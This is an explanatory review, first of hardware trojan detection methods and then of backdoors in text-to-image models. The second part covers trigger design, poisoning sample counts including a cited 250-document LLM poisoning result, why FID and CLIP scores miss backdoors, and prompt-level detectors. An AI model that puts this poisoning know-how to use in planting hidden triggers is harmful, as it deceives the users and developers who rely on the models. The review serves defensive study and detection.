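Huang and colleagues measured a trojan's visibility by its relative switching:

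relative switching = extra switches caused by the trojan / total switches in the clean circuit.

A test set's sensitivity to a trojan is the highest relative switching that any of its vector pairs produces. The team calculated this for 1,000 random trojans in each of eight ISCAS circuits.

MERS increased switching in the trojans, but also in the rest of the circuit. In the c3540 circuit, total switching rose from 649 with random vectors to 808 with MERS, and sensitivity to eight-signal trojans fell by 28%. Across the eight circuits, MERS was on average less sensitive than MERO.

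The team fixed this by changing the order of the vectors. One version puts similar vectors next to each other, so fewer inputs change at a time. The other simulates every possible next vector and picks the one with the highest value of 5 × rare switches − total switches. The table gives the average change in sensitivity.

| Order of the MERS vectors | Trigger signals | Compared with random vectors | Compared with MERO |
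|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | +10% | −24% |
| | 8 | +19% | −12% |
| Similar vectors together | 4 | +138% | +53% |
| | 8 | +108% | +41% |
| Chosen by simulation | 4 | +152% | +62% |
| | 8 | +97% | +39% |

A few circuits account for much of the improvement. For eight-signal trojans, putting similar vectors together raised sensitivity over random vectors by 349% in c3540 and 218% in c7552, but by only 22% to 51% in half of the circuits. Reordering the vectors for c7552 this way took 25 seconds, compared with nearly 18 hours using simulation.

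These are simulated switch counts, not measured currents, so they show how much stronger the trojan's signal becomes but not how many trojans a tester would detect among real chips with process variation. In s35932, the largest circuit tested, the average trojan's sensitivity rose from 0.5% to 0.7%. That circuit has only 6,500 nodes, and the same trojan in a full processor would be a far smaller share of the total. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest dividing a large chip into regions and testing one at a time while minimizing switching in the others.

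Later test generators produced much larger gains. *MaxSense* (Lyu and Mishra, 2020) chose vector pairs that maximize switching in suspicious regions and minimize it elsewhere. Its sensitivity was 62 times that of earlier test generators on average, and it generated tests 13 times faster.

### Doing without a clean chip

Even better tests need a golden reference. Fingerprinting gets its reference by taking chips apart, which is expensive. One alternative is to calculate from the design what a clean chip should do, but an ordinary simulation describes a typical chip, and every real chip differs from it.

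In 2016, Ismari, Lamech and colleagues tried to separate a trojan's delay from random variation between chips by averaging each path's delay over many chips. According to UNM, the random variation averages out, while the trojan's delay remains because it affects the same paths on every altered chip. The tester can then compare the average with a single simulation of a typical chip. The method needs an on-chip circuit that can measure delays to about 25 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). It works best if the foundry altered every chip, because if only one in ten had the trojan, the average would include only a tenth of the extra delay.

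Another approach compares different parts of the same chip. Aarestad, Acharyya and colleagues (2010) measured leakage current at four power connections at once. A trojan near one connection affects the current there more than at the others, while chip-wide variation tends to change all four currents together. They tested this on 45 real chips with built-in transistors that could imitate a trojan at any of 4,000 places. They tried nine of those places, with currents from 8 to 62 microamps. For each pair of connections, they plotted one current against the other and drew limits around the trojan-free results. A chip was suspect if it fell outside the limits on any of the six plots.

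The team detected more of the imitation trojans when they used small calibration circuits on the chip to correct for differences in each chip's wiring. But they got their golden reference by switching the trojans off and measuring the same chips again, which a buyer can't do.

### Learning from power traces

A machine-learning detector can use patterns learned from examples instead of explicit limits. Two 2026 papers do this with power traces, which record a chip's power consumption over time. Both papers have the same lead author, Hasala Senevirathne, and use the same public dataset.

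The recordings come from a SAKURA-G test board with a Spartan-6 FPGA, a chip whose logic the user configures after manufacture. The FPGA ran a clean AES encryption circuit and versions containing trojans from Trust-Hub. Clean and altered circuits could therefore run on the same chip, which removes much of the process variation that makes detection hard in practice. The two papers differ on how much variation is left, with one describing recordings from a single chip per benchmark and the other from two boards.

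*PATCH-FFT* (Senevirathne and Rezaei, 2026) studied eight trojans that leak an encryption key. Each power trace contains 2,500 measurements taken during one encryption. A Fourier transform converts the trace into a spectrum, which shows how strongly the power varies at each frequency. A repeating signal that is hard to see in the trace can show up as a peak in the spectrum. A transformer neural network then processes the spectrum in short sections and classifies the circuit as clean or not.

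The dormant trojans in these tests were real circuits whose triggers had not activated.

| Trojan | How it leaks the key | Accuracy, dormant | Accuracy, active |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-T600 | Leakage current | 77.3% | 83.6% |
| AES-T2000 | Leakage current | 88.4% | 92.1% |
| AES-T700 | Dynamic power | 96.7% | 99.2% |
| AES-T800 | Dynamic power | 100% | 100% |
| AES-T1000 | Dynamic power | 95.5% | 97.8% |
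| AES-T400 | Radio signal | 89.2% | 92.4% |
| AES-T1600 | Radio signal | 82.8% | 84.3% |
| AES-T1700 | Radio signal | 86.6% | 89.1% |

The average was 89.6% for dormant trojans and 92.3% for active ones. Guessing would give about 50%, because the numbers of clean and altered traces were similar. The trojans that leak through dynamic power were easiest to find because they contain counters and other logic that run with the clock even before the trigger activates. A dormant trojan without such logic would be harder to detect. The lowest score was for a trojan that leaks through small changes in leakage current.

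These results don't show that the program can find an unknown trojan. Senevirathne and Rezaei trained a separate model for each trojan, using traces from the clean circuit and from the circuit with that trojan, then tested it on other traces from the same collection. A buyer with such training data would already know what the trojan looked like. They left tests on custom-made chips and on trojans absent from the training data for future work.

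To imitate process variation, they artificially altered the test traces. Accuracy on dormant trojans fell from 89.6% to 88.7% at 5% variation, and to 80.4% at 20%. This suggests that the program tolerates some noise, but real chips may vary in more complicated ways.

*Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (Senevirathne, Vishwakarma and Rezaei, 2026) describes a method that depends less on examples of trojans. The team trained a neural network only on clean traces to predict the next power measurement from the previous 50. The network, a neural controlled differential equation, treats the measurements as a continuous curve and learns how its internal state should change along that curve. If its predictions for a new trace are unusually bad, the circuit may have been altered. The team still needed some labelled traces from altered circuits to decide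 how large an error should count as suspicious.

The team simulated dormant trojans by adding random noise to clean traces, instead of measuring real ones, and recorded how often the program detected the noise. The detection rate was 55.7% for noise at 1% of the trace's peak, 80.2% at 3% and 92.2% at 5%. The team considers detection reliable from 3%, but acknowledges that real trojans may not resemble random noise.

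That threshold is high compared with the smallest known trojans. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, A2's trigger used less than 0.01% of the processor's power.

### Comparing microscope images with the design

Imaging avoids most of these problems because it checks the chip's structure directly, so it doesn't matter how little power a trojan uses or what activates it. The designer's layout file serves as the golden reference, so the tester doesn't need a clean chip.

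Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested this on four real chips from successive manufacturing generations, named 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, where smaller numbers mean smaller features. Designers build such chips mainly from standard cells, ready-made blocks that each perform a simple function such as AND. They put filler cells, which have no logical function, in the gaps.

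A red team changed the design files for each chip because nobody could alter the finished chips, according to All About Circuits, an electronics news site. The team made ten changes per chip, adding four logic cells where there should have been filler and replacing six cells with different ones. A blue team then had to find where each chip differed from its design, without knowing where the changes were.

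The cells are in the chip's lowest layer, underneath the wiring, so the blue team milled and etched away silicon from the back of each chip. They then took thousands of pictures with a scanning electron microscope. Software matched the pictures to the layout and cut out an image of every cell. Where the layout had filler, the software checked for vias, small vertical contacts that appear as bright dots and indicate a logic cell. It compared each logic cell with a reference image of the same cell type.

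| Chip | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The software found 37 of the 40 changes. It also raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells (about one in 6,600), few enough for people to check by eye. Dust or debris affected 161 cells. The analysis took another two to five hours per chip.

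The electrical methods are much worse at detecting small changes. One cell is about 0.0002% of the cells in the 90-nanometre chip, while fingerprinting detected trojans as small as about 0.01% of the circuit's size in simulation. But the images cover only the layer that contains the cells, so they wouldn't reveal a change made entirely in the wiring above it.

This imaging also can't clear the chips a company uses, because it destroys the ones it checks. If imaging never missed a change, one sample would be enough to catch a foundry that altered every chip. If the foundry altered one in 100, the tester would have to image about 300 randomly chosen chips for a 95% chance of finding an altered one. At the average imaging time of these four chips, that would take one microscope about 15 months of continuous work. Some methods leave the chip intact, but Dorschel and colleagues note that X-ray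 imaging at the necessary resolution currently requires a particle accelerator and that infrared imaging shows too little detail.

### When different cells look the same

All three changes the blue team missed were in the 28-nanometre chip. At the time, the team thought better images and software might solve the problem. In innovations-report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, team member Steffen Becker said machine learning could probably improve detection enough to find the missed changes.

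In 2026 Dorschel and colleagues, including Becker, studied the same images to test whether poor image quality was to blame. They averaged out noise by combining 50 examples of each cell type into one reference pattern of vias, then compared the patterns of cells with the same width but different functions. Most were easy to distinguish, but some looked the same or almost the same, especially in the 28-nanometre technology. The team concluded that the similarity is largely a property of the standard-cell library, the collection of cells available to the designer, so better pictures of the same kind may not remove the problem.

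Better analysis still improved results on the original test. Dorschel and colleagues flagged a cell if its pattern matched another cell type better than the type listed in the design. Their method found all the red team's changes, including the three that the first software missed, and raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. It raised more on the 65-nanometre chip because bright spots in the images looked like vias.

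This perfect score depends on which cells the red team happened to replace, because two cell types with the same pattern would still look identical in these images. Dorschel and colleagues recommend checking each library for such cells and setting the design software to avoid them in chips that need high security. They expect this to have little effect on the chip's size or speed, but it can't help with chips already made.

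Their conclusions apply to images taken from the back of the chip. Microscopy that also shows differences in doping might distinguish some of the matching cells, but applying it evenly across a whole chip would be expensive. They didn't test whether electrical measurements or functional tests could find replacements that don't show up in the images.

### Analysing the netlist before manufacture

Comparing a chip with its design can't reveal a trojan that was already in the design, such as one in a block bought from another company. Netlist analysis looks for such trojans before manufacture by searching for unusual structures, without having to activate the trigger or measure anything.

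*ADVERSARIAL* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2026) rewrites each netlist using only AND gates and inversions, so that similar circuits have similar structures. Their program learns which connections are common in the design and ranks gates by how unusual their surroundings are. It needs neither a clean version of the design nor examples of known trojans. The largest netlist had 9.87 million nodes.

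On average, the program had an AUC of 0.84, which means that a randomly chosen trojan gate ranked above a randomly chosen clean gate 84% of the time. The top 10% of the list contained 60% of the trojan gates on average. This share ranged from 100% in a multiplier to 10% in the circuit s15850, which is no better than checking gates at random. In the largest netlist it was 90%, but the top 10% contained almost a million nodes. Finding one trojan gate might lead an engineer to the rest of the trojan, but finding it among so many harmless ones would take a lot of work. Test circuitry and power-saving logic can also look unusual, but the Trust-Hub circuits in the experiment contained no test circuitry.

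Netlist analysis can't detect a trojan added at the foundry, because the foundry changes the layout or the silicon after the designer has finished the netlist. Side-channel measurements can detect changes made during manufacture, so Popryho and colleagues regard them as complementary to their method.

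## How few poisoned samples can plant a backdoor in a text-to-image model?

Someone who can fine-tune a text-to-image model can plant a backdoor with four to ten pictures, and someone who edits its weights directly needs none. There is much less evidence that a few poisoned pictures among the billions on the web could do the same to a model that someone else trains from scratch. In most published cases, the backdoored model scores about as well as a clean one on standard measures of picture quality.

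### Triggers, from odd characters to whole meanings

Some triggers are unusual characters, such as the one used by Rickrolling, one of the earliest backdoors for text-to-image models. Its trigger is a non-Latin character that can pass for an ordinary letter. A person reading "A boat on a lake" would hardly notice that one "o" was Cyrillic. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that a program that checks character codes would easily catch it.

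Other triggers are single words. *BAGM* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023), a study of hidden advertising in image models, tried everyday words such as "coffee" and code-like strings such as "C47", which hardly anyone would type by chance.

A trigger can also be an ordinary phrase. In one backdoor from *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack* (Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2023), "beautiful car" produced a dog, while "beautiful" and "car" gave normal pictures on their own. A tester who generated one picture for each of CLIP's 49,408 tokens would have missed it. The phrases that Dai and colleagues used were easier to set off. In a prompt such as "a banana and a hand", the word "hand" had the most effect, and it was usually enough by itself when the planted picture was detailed. Replacing "hand" with "foot" often triggered the backdoor too. People often ask for hands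 and cats, so ordinary use could set off such a backdoor by accident.

The broadest triggers are meanings rather than particular words. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that responds to a scene, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden, however the user words it, so there is no fixed string for a tester to find. It worked on all 100 paraphrases tested, none of which had been used to plant it. When one element of the scene was missing, the payload still appeared in 3% to 18% of cases on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and in up to 38% on SDXL, a larger model. Unrelated prompts never activated it.

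### How much of the picture stays normal

Lin and colleagues sort payloads into five classes: producing one fixed image, adding a patch, adding an object, replacing an object and changing the style. A fixed image leaves nothing of what the user asked for. For three of the other classes, they measured how much of the requested content survives. GPT-4o listed everything in the prompt that the payload was supposed to leave unchanged, turned each item into a yes-or-no question and answered the questions from the picture. If the payload replaced the dog in "a dog on a beach" with a cat, one question would be whether the picture shows a beach.

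The table gives their results for Stable Diffusion 1.5. "Rest correct" is the share of those questions answered yes. Huang and colleagues adapted Textual Inversion and DreamBooth, and the other names are published backdoors.

| Payload | Backdoor | Poisoned samples | Payload appears | Rest correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch added | BadT2I | 500 | 99.6% | 89.7% |
| | BiBadDiff | 850 | 34.1% | 25.7% |
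| Style changed | BadT2I | 500 | 91.3% | 90.7% |
| | Rickrolling | 51,200 | 96.3% | 65.9% |
| Object replaced | EvilEdit | 0 | 61.1% | 85.3% |
| | BadT2I | 500 | 40.3% | 82.2% |
| | DreamBooth | 6 | 51.3% | 60.2% |
| | Textual Inversion | 6 | 88.7% | 30.3% |
| | Rickrolling | 25,600 | 96.8% | 5.5% |

On prompts without a trigger, most of these models scored between 83% and 86% on similar questions, so a score of 85% or 90% in the last column means that everything outside the payload is about as accurate as usual. Among the backdoors that replace an object, the two that produced the planted cat most reliably also lost most of the scene around it.

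This difference affects detection because detectors that rely on the trigger dominating the whole picture are weak against backdoors that change only one kind of object. *Fine-grained Prompt Screening* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) calls these backdoors class-specific, and calls a backdoor universal if its trigger overrides the whole prompt. It counts Rickrolling as universal, which fits Rickrolling's 5.5%, although Lin and colleagues classify it as object replacement because of what it was meant to do.

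A payload can be even subtler, as in *BAGM*, where a prompt for coffee still produces coffee, but with a Starbucks logo. An image classifier assigned 88% of the pictures from one backdoored version of Stable Diffusion to the planted brand, about six times the rate for the clean model. A captioning program mentioned the brand in only 39% of its captions. The trigger is so common that any tester would activate it, but a tester who relied on captions would miss most of the branded images.

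### Where the change sits

A backdoor can be planted outside a model's weights. One variant in *BAGM* alters the software that turns words into token numbers. Inspecting only the weights would not reveal it, though Vice and colleagues expect an expert to spot the altered code easily.

Rickrolling and a second *BAGM* variant change the text encoder. Textual Inversion adds a new token with its own vector and leaves the main network unchanged. EvilEdit and Chen and colleagues' backdoor change the cross-attention weights. DreamBooth and a third *BAGM* variant retrain the denoising network, while *BadBlocks* (2025) changes only a few of its blocks. Dai and colleagues trained a LoRA, so their backdoor fits in a small add-on file.

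The backdoor's location determines what a buyer can learn by comparing files. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses a published CLIP text encoder, so anyone can check a downloaded copy against the original. A program could also compare the tokenizer's list with the published one and find any added entries at once, although Huang and colleagues thought it would be difficult to search for them among tens of thousands. The buyer would still have to work out whether a new entry was harmless, since many legitimate models add words this way. A LoRA is harder to check like this because the entire file consists of changes.

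### Backdoors from six or ten pictures

Well-known personalisation methods like Textual Inversion and DreamBooth teach a model one particular thing, such as the user's own dog, from a few photographs. Huang and colleagues showed that the same methods can tie a trigger to the wrong object using four to six images.

The researchers tested two triggers with five planted objects and generated 100 pictures for each combination. CLIP then classified each picture as closer to the planted object or to the object named in the prompt. The planted object appeared in 99% to 100% of the pictures with Textual Inversion, and in 44% to 100% with DreamBooth.

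Later tests by other teams found lower success rates. Using six images, Lin and colleagues measured 88.7% for Textual Inversion with GPT-4o as the judge, but 76.3% with an ordinary image classifier. For DreamBooth, the rates were 51.3% and 43.3%. Chen and colleagues measured 74.5% for their version of a personalisation backdoor. Six images can therefore plant a backdoor that usually works, but the 99% figure looks like the top of the range. The choice of judge alone can change the result by 12 percentage points.

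Dai and colleagues report an attack success rate above 90% with ten poisoned samples, each a prompt paired with a picture. They used LoRA to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDXL and FLUX.1, which has 12 billion parameters. Each training set also included three clean pairs. The payload was a fixed image. They generated ten pictures per prompt and counted a success if the result was closer, by CLIP similarity, to the payload image than to a clean model's picture for the same prompt without the trigger.

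Success depended heavily on the planted image. The table shows results averaged over the three models and three triggers, and compares the specially prepared samples with the same number of unaltered ones.

| Planted image | Prepared samples | Unaltered samples |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed picture | 100% | 70% |
| Chessboard | 86% | 14% |
| Plain yellow | 58% | 0% |

The "over 90%" figure fits the detailed pictures, but prepared samples average 81% across all three kinds of image. Ten pictures per prompt is a small test, since a backdoor that worked only 74% of the time would still succeed ten times out of ten in about one test in 20. But all nine combinations with detailed pictures scored ten out of ten, so chance is unlikely to explain that row.

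A triggered picture can look wrong even when it doesn't match the planted image. Five people rated how unrelated the triggered pictures were to their prompts, on a scale up to 5. For the plain yellow image, the average ratings ranged from 2.1 to 5. In some cases the average was 5 even though only 60% or 70% of the pictures were successes according to CLIP. A tester who only needs to notice that something is wrong may therefore do better than the attack success rate suggests.

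### A small count or a small share?

Dai and colleagues contrast their ten samples with *BAGM*, which they say needed a poisoning rate of 5% to reach 85% success. This compares a count with a rate. Ten of the thirteen pairs in Dai's training sets were poisoned, a rate of 77%. *BAGM* reports its own training data as a count of 250 pictures for each of three brands. Its success rate on Stable Diffusion, as measured by the image classifier, was 88% when the change was in the text encoder and 76% when it was in the denoising network. The payloads also differ: one backdoor adds a logo and the other replaces the whole picture.

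"Few" can mean a small number of samples in a small fine-tuning set, or a small fraction of an enormous training set. Huang and colleagues helped show how much this difference matters by keeping the training set at six pictures and varying how many showed the planted dog. The rest were ordinary pictures of the object named in the prompt.

| Dog pictures out of six | Textual Inversion, car | Textual Inversion, fridge | DreamBooth, car | DreamBooth, fridge |
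|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 75% | 49% | 0% | 60% |
| 4 | 73% | 77% | 3% | 100% |
| 5 | 98% | 99% | 15% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 77% | 100% |

The backdoor almost never worked when two of the six training pictures showed dogs. Each additional dog picture raised both the number of dog pictures and their share of the training set, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. In this experiment, a handful of samples worked reliably only when they made up most or all of the training set.

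That doesn't stop someone who fine-tunes a model and then publishes it, because that person chooses the whole training set. Such an attacker can even do without training pictures. EvilEdit changes the weights directly, and Lin and colleagues used it to plant a backdoor in 17 seconds. There is strong evidence that anyone who downloads a model or an add-on file from a stranger faces this risk.

The poisoned share matters much more when the attacker can only add pictures to someone else's training data. At 5%, a set of a billion pictures would need 50 million poisoned ones. Results for small shares are mixed. BiBadDiff, which poisons the data without changing the training procedure, worked only 34% of the time in Lin and colleagues' tests, and they concluded that this kind of attack is less effective in realistic conditions. *BadBlocks* reports that its planted images lose quality when the share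 falls below 10%. *TooBad* (2026) reports 93% success in diffusion models at a share of 1%, where the earlier methods it tested never worked, and 68.4% at 0.2%, which would still be two million pictures in a set of a billion.

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) explains why the poisoned share of the whole dataset may be the wrong measure. A model may train on billions of pictures, but typically only thousands of them relate to any one concept. A hundred poisoned pictures would be 0.00001% of a billion but 2% of 5,000. Shan and colleagues report that fewer than 100 poisoned samples could control what SDXL produced for a chosen prompt. The attack has no hidden trigger, so it is not a backdoor in the sense used here. If the chosen prompt were "dog", everyone who asked for a dog would get the wrong picture, and a functional test would find the problem immediately.

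In other kinds of model, poisoning a tiny share of the training data can be enough to plant a backdoor. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) poisoned the training of CLIP, which doesn't generate images. On CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned pictures, 50 to 75 poisoned samples planted backdoors that put the attacker's chosen match among the top five results more than 80% of the time.

The other result, from researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, concerns language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not. The larger models were trained on proportionally more text, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text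 and 0.00016% of the largest's. The payload was a denial of service, which stops the model from giving useful answers.

If image models behaved the same way, a few hundred poisoned pictures might be enough however large the dataset. The few-sample results from personalisation and LoRA can't settle this, because those experiments started from a trained model and used at most thirteen training examples. A comparable test would put the same number of poisoned pictures into datasets of very different sizes and train an image model from scratch on each.

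### Why quality checks pass most backdoored models

Developers usually judge an image model with two kinds of score. One is the CLIP score, which measures how well each picture matches its prompt. The other is FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), which compares a large set of generated pictures with a set of real photographs. A neural network turns every picture into a list of features, and the formula compares the two sets:

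FID = |*m* − *m*′|<sup>2</sup> + Tr(*C* + *C*′ − 2(*CC*′)<sup>1/2</sup>).

Here *m* and *m*′ are the average features of the two sets, *C* and *C*′ are tables of how the features vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a table. A lower FID means the generated pictures, as a group, are more like the photographs.

Chen and colleagues calculated both scores for a clean model and seven backdoored ones, using 5,000 ordinary captions as prompts for FID. VillanDiffusion plants a fixed image, and IBA uses a sentence structure as its trigger.

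| Model | Attack success rate | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 24.49 | 26.44 |
| VillanDiffusion | 90.8% | 24.48 | 26.45 |
| Personalisation | 74.5% | 24.43 | 25.15 |
| Rickrolling | 97.6% | 24.81 | 26.92 |
| EvilEdit | 100% | 24.21 | 26.82 |
| BadT2I | 53.6% | 24.43 | 27.09 |
| IBA | 66.2% | 48.70 | 15.85 |
| Chen and colleagues' own | 100% | 23.83 | 25.32 |

Six of the seven have an FID within 0.7 of the clean model's, and five of those score slightly better than it. These scores are weak evidence of whether a model has a backdoor, because the test prompts seldom contain the trigger. Even if one did, it would account for only one of the 5,000 images averaged. An everyday trigger such as "coffee" would appear more often, but a picture of a cup with a logo on it still matches a prompt for coffee.

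Some backdoors do fail these checks. IBA roughly doubled the FID. In Lin and colleagues' tests, BiBadDiff reached an FID of 105, and its pictures matched only 19% of what clean prompts asked for. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, models backdoored with DreamBooth responded to a plain request for a backpack with a recognisable one only 9% of the time on average, compared with 98% for the clean model. With Textual Inversion the figure stayed at 99%. A buyer who tried a few ordinary prompts would probably reject the DreamBooth models as broken, without learning that they had a backdoor.

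Smaller changes are harder to interpret. Dai and colleagues call the loss of quality from their backdoor negligible. On 1,000 pictures per model, FID improved from 26.4 to 24.3 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but worsened from 7.4 to 9.6 for SDXL and from 8.7 to 10.9 for FLUX.1. Increases of 25% to 30% are not obviously negligible, but a buyer would need the clean model's score under the same conditions to notice them, and fine-tuning without a backdoor can also change FID.

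Comparing individual pictures is more sensitive. Chen and colleagues compared each backdoored model with the clean one on clean prompts using LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look, with 0 meaning identical. VillanDiffusion had the highest LPIPS of the seven, 0.67, although its FID was almost exactly the clean model's. Its pictures looked different from the clean model's but were as good on average. A buyer who has the base model can run the same comparison, although honest fine-tuning changes the pictures too. The comparison can also miss a backdoor that doesn't change the main network, as with the Textual Inversion model in Lin and colleagues' tests, which had an LPIPS of only 0.0055.

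## Can a backdoor be recognised from the generated images?

A backdoor can often be recognised from the generated images, but only once someone has typed the trigger. The best published detector that uses only prompts and images caught about 95% of triggered prompts in its developers' tests and wrongly flagged about 15% of clean ones. An earlier detector of the same kind works well mainly when the trigger determines the whole image.

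Both are black-box, input-level detectors, which check one prompt at a time. A web service could use either as a filter and withhold the image for any prompt the detector flags.

### Pictures that look too much alike

The detector in *UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) relies on the idea that a trigger overrides the rest of the prompt. Adding a few unrelated words to a clean prompt changes the picture noticeably, whereas a triggered prompt should still produce the planted image after the same words are added.

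UFID makes four copies of the user's prompt and adds a random phrase to the end of each, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer". It generates a picture for each copy and for the original prompt. CLIP converts every picture into a vector that describes its content, and UFID compares the vectors in pairs. Two pictures with nearly the same content have a similarity close to 1.

The program combines these similarities into one score, the graph density, which treats the pictures as points in a network and the similarities as the strength of the links between them:

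density = Σ<sub>*i*<*j*</sub> *s<sub>ij</sub>* / (*n*(*n* − 1)),

where *n* is the number of pictures and *s<sub>ij</sub>* is the similarity of pictures *i* and *j*. Five pictures form ten pairs. If every pair had a similarity of 0.9, the density would be 9/20, or 0.45, which is half the average similarity. A high density means that the extra words made little difference, so the program flags the prompt.

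The threshold comes from 20 prompts known to be clean. The program generates a picture for each prompt, calculates each picture's average similarity to the others, and uses the highest average, adjusted to the same scale, as the threshold.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, UFID had an average AUC of 0.89, so a triggered prompt scored higher than a clean one about 89% of the time. The prompts came from two narrow collections of captions, one for faces and one for Pokémon pictures. UFID did best on VillanDiffusion, which plants one fixed image (0.94 and 0.96 on the two collections), and worst on Textual Inversion, which replaces an object (0.81 and 0.82).

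Guan and colleagues also support the idea with a theorem, but it covers only models that start from random noise without a prompt. The theorem assumes that clean images vary more than triggered ones, so it can't show that this is true of any particular backdoor.

### When only part of the picture changes

A backdoor that replaces dogs with cats can still produce varied pictures. One prompt might produce a cat on a beach and another a cat in a kitchen, and these pictures differ about as much as the same scenes with dogs would. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that UFID is limited when triggered pictures are as varied as clean ones.

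*BlackMirror* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) measured the effect for several payloads. The table shows the average similarity between pictures, which UFID relies on, and the average CLIP similarity between a picture and its prompt.

| Payload | Backdoor | Between pictures, clean | Between pictures, triggered | Picture and prompt, clean | Picture and prompt, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed image | VillanDiffusion | 0.817 | 0.945 | 0.292 | 0.198 |
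| Whole prompt replaced | Rickrolling | 0.799 | 0.931 | 0.318 | 0.251 |
| Dog replaced by cat | BadT2I | 0.748 | 0.757 | 0.321 | 0.305 |
| Patch added | BadT2I | 0.748 | 0.767 | 0.321 | 0.320 |
| Black-and-white style | BadT2I | 0.748 | 0.764 | 0.321 | 0.319 |
| Black-and-white style | Rickrolling | 0.799 | 0.806 | 0.320 | 0.292 |

The first two payloads raise the similarity between pictures by about 0.13, and the others raise it by less than 0.02. Similarity varies by more than that from one clean prompt to another. In the VillanDiffusion test, the clean pictures were more alike on average than BadT2I's triggered ones, so a threshold low enough to catch BadT2I would also flag many clean prompts.

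Other teams that ran UFID found the same weakness. *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (2024) reports that UFID detected 87% to 89% of triggered prompts when the payload replaced the whole picture, but only about 17% when it changed the style. In *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), UFID's AUC (0.5 is chance) was 0.99 for VillanDiffusion and 0.98 for Rickrolling, but 0.70 for BadT2I and 0.53 for EvilEdit.

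The same paper shows that detection depends heavily on the threshold. It reports F1 scores, which combine the share of triggered prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that were triggered. A perfect detector scores 100. With one fixed threshold, UFID's F1 was only 66 for VillanDiffusion, even though it ranked triggered prompts above clean ones almost every time. The average over five backdoors was 34. A service that didn't know which backdoor it faced couldn't choose the right threshold for it.

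UFID did worst in the most recent test, reported in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The test used 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts for each of five backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and UFID classified between 52.7% and 71.5% of them correctly, depending on the backdoor. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has a different architecture, its accuracy was only 42.2%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

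### Why a single match score fails

If a backdoor makes the model draw a cat when the prompt is for a dog, the image doesn't match the prompt, so a detector could look for such mismatches. Guan and colleagues tried to fix UFID this way, by adding a score that rises as the CLIP similarity between prompt and image falls. On 100 prompts for each of BadT2I's three payloads, the combined detector had an AUC of 0.94 for replaced objects, 0.90 for patches and 0.86 for styles.

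Li, Xu and colleagues tested the match score alone. On average it caught 72% of triggered prompts but also flagged 42.5% of clean ones. CLIP summarises the whole prompt in one vector and the whole picture in another. If a cat replaces the dog in "a fluffy dog jumps excitedly in the snow", the picture still shows a fluffy animal jumping in snow, and the similarity in the table falls by only 0.016. A black-and-white picture of a dog matches a prompt for a dog almost as well as a colour one does, and the patch makes practically no difference to the score.

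These measurements are hard to reconcile with the high scores for the repaired UFID. For patches and BadT2I's style change, neither of the repaired UFID's two components differs much between clean and triggered prompts. The teams used different prompts and planted different content, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

Looking at smaller regions of the picture helps a little. When Li, Xu and colleagues compared separate segments with the prompt, the average F1 rose from 66 to 71. Directly using a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, gave 69.

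### Differences that persist

BlackMirror, a detector by Li, Xu and colleagues, also looks for mismatches between the prompt and the image, but it compares them one object at a time and then checks whether each mismatch persists.

A language model first lists the objects mentioned in the prompt. A vision-language model then lists the objects in the picture five times, and the program keeps those that appear in at least three of the lists. This vote removes many background details that the vision-language model lists only occasionally. In tests on backdoors that replace objects, the vote lowered the false positive rate by about five percentage points. It also cut the time per prompt by about four seconds, because fewer objects needed checking.

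The program then compares the two lists and treats objects on both as safe. Objects only in the picture are additions, and objects only in the prompt are omissions. A backdoor could cause either, but ordinary image models also add objects that the prompt didn't mention, such as trees, and leave out objects that it did, such as umbrellas.

To separate the two, BlackMirror makes new versions of the prompt by randomly deleting safe objects. The trigger should remain, because the safe objects probably have nothing to do with it. The program generates five pictures from these versions and has the vision-language model answer a yes-or-no question about each suspicious object, such as "Does this image contain a cat?" It converts the model's scores for the two answers, *l*<sub>yes</sub> and *l*<sub>no</sub>, into a probability that the object is present:

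*s* = exp(*l*<sub>yes</sub>) / (exp(*l*<sub>yes</sub>) + exp(*l*<sub>no</sub>)).

The stability score is the average of *s* over the five pictures for an addition, and the average of 1 − *s* for an omission. BlackMirror flags the prompt if any object's score exceeds 0.999.

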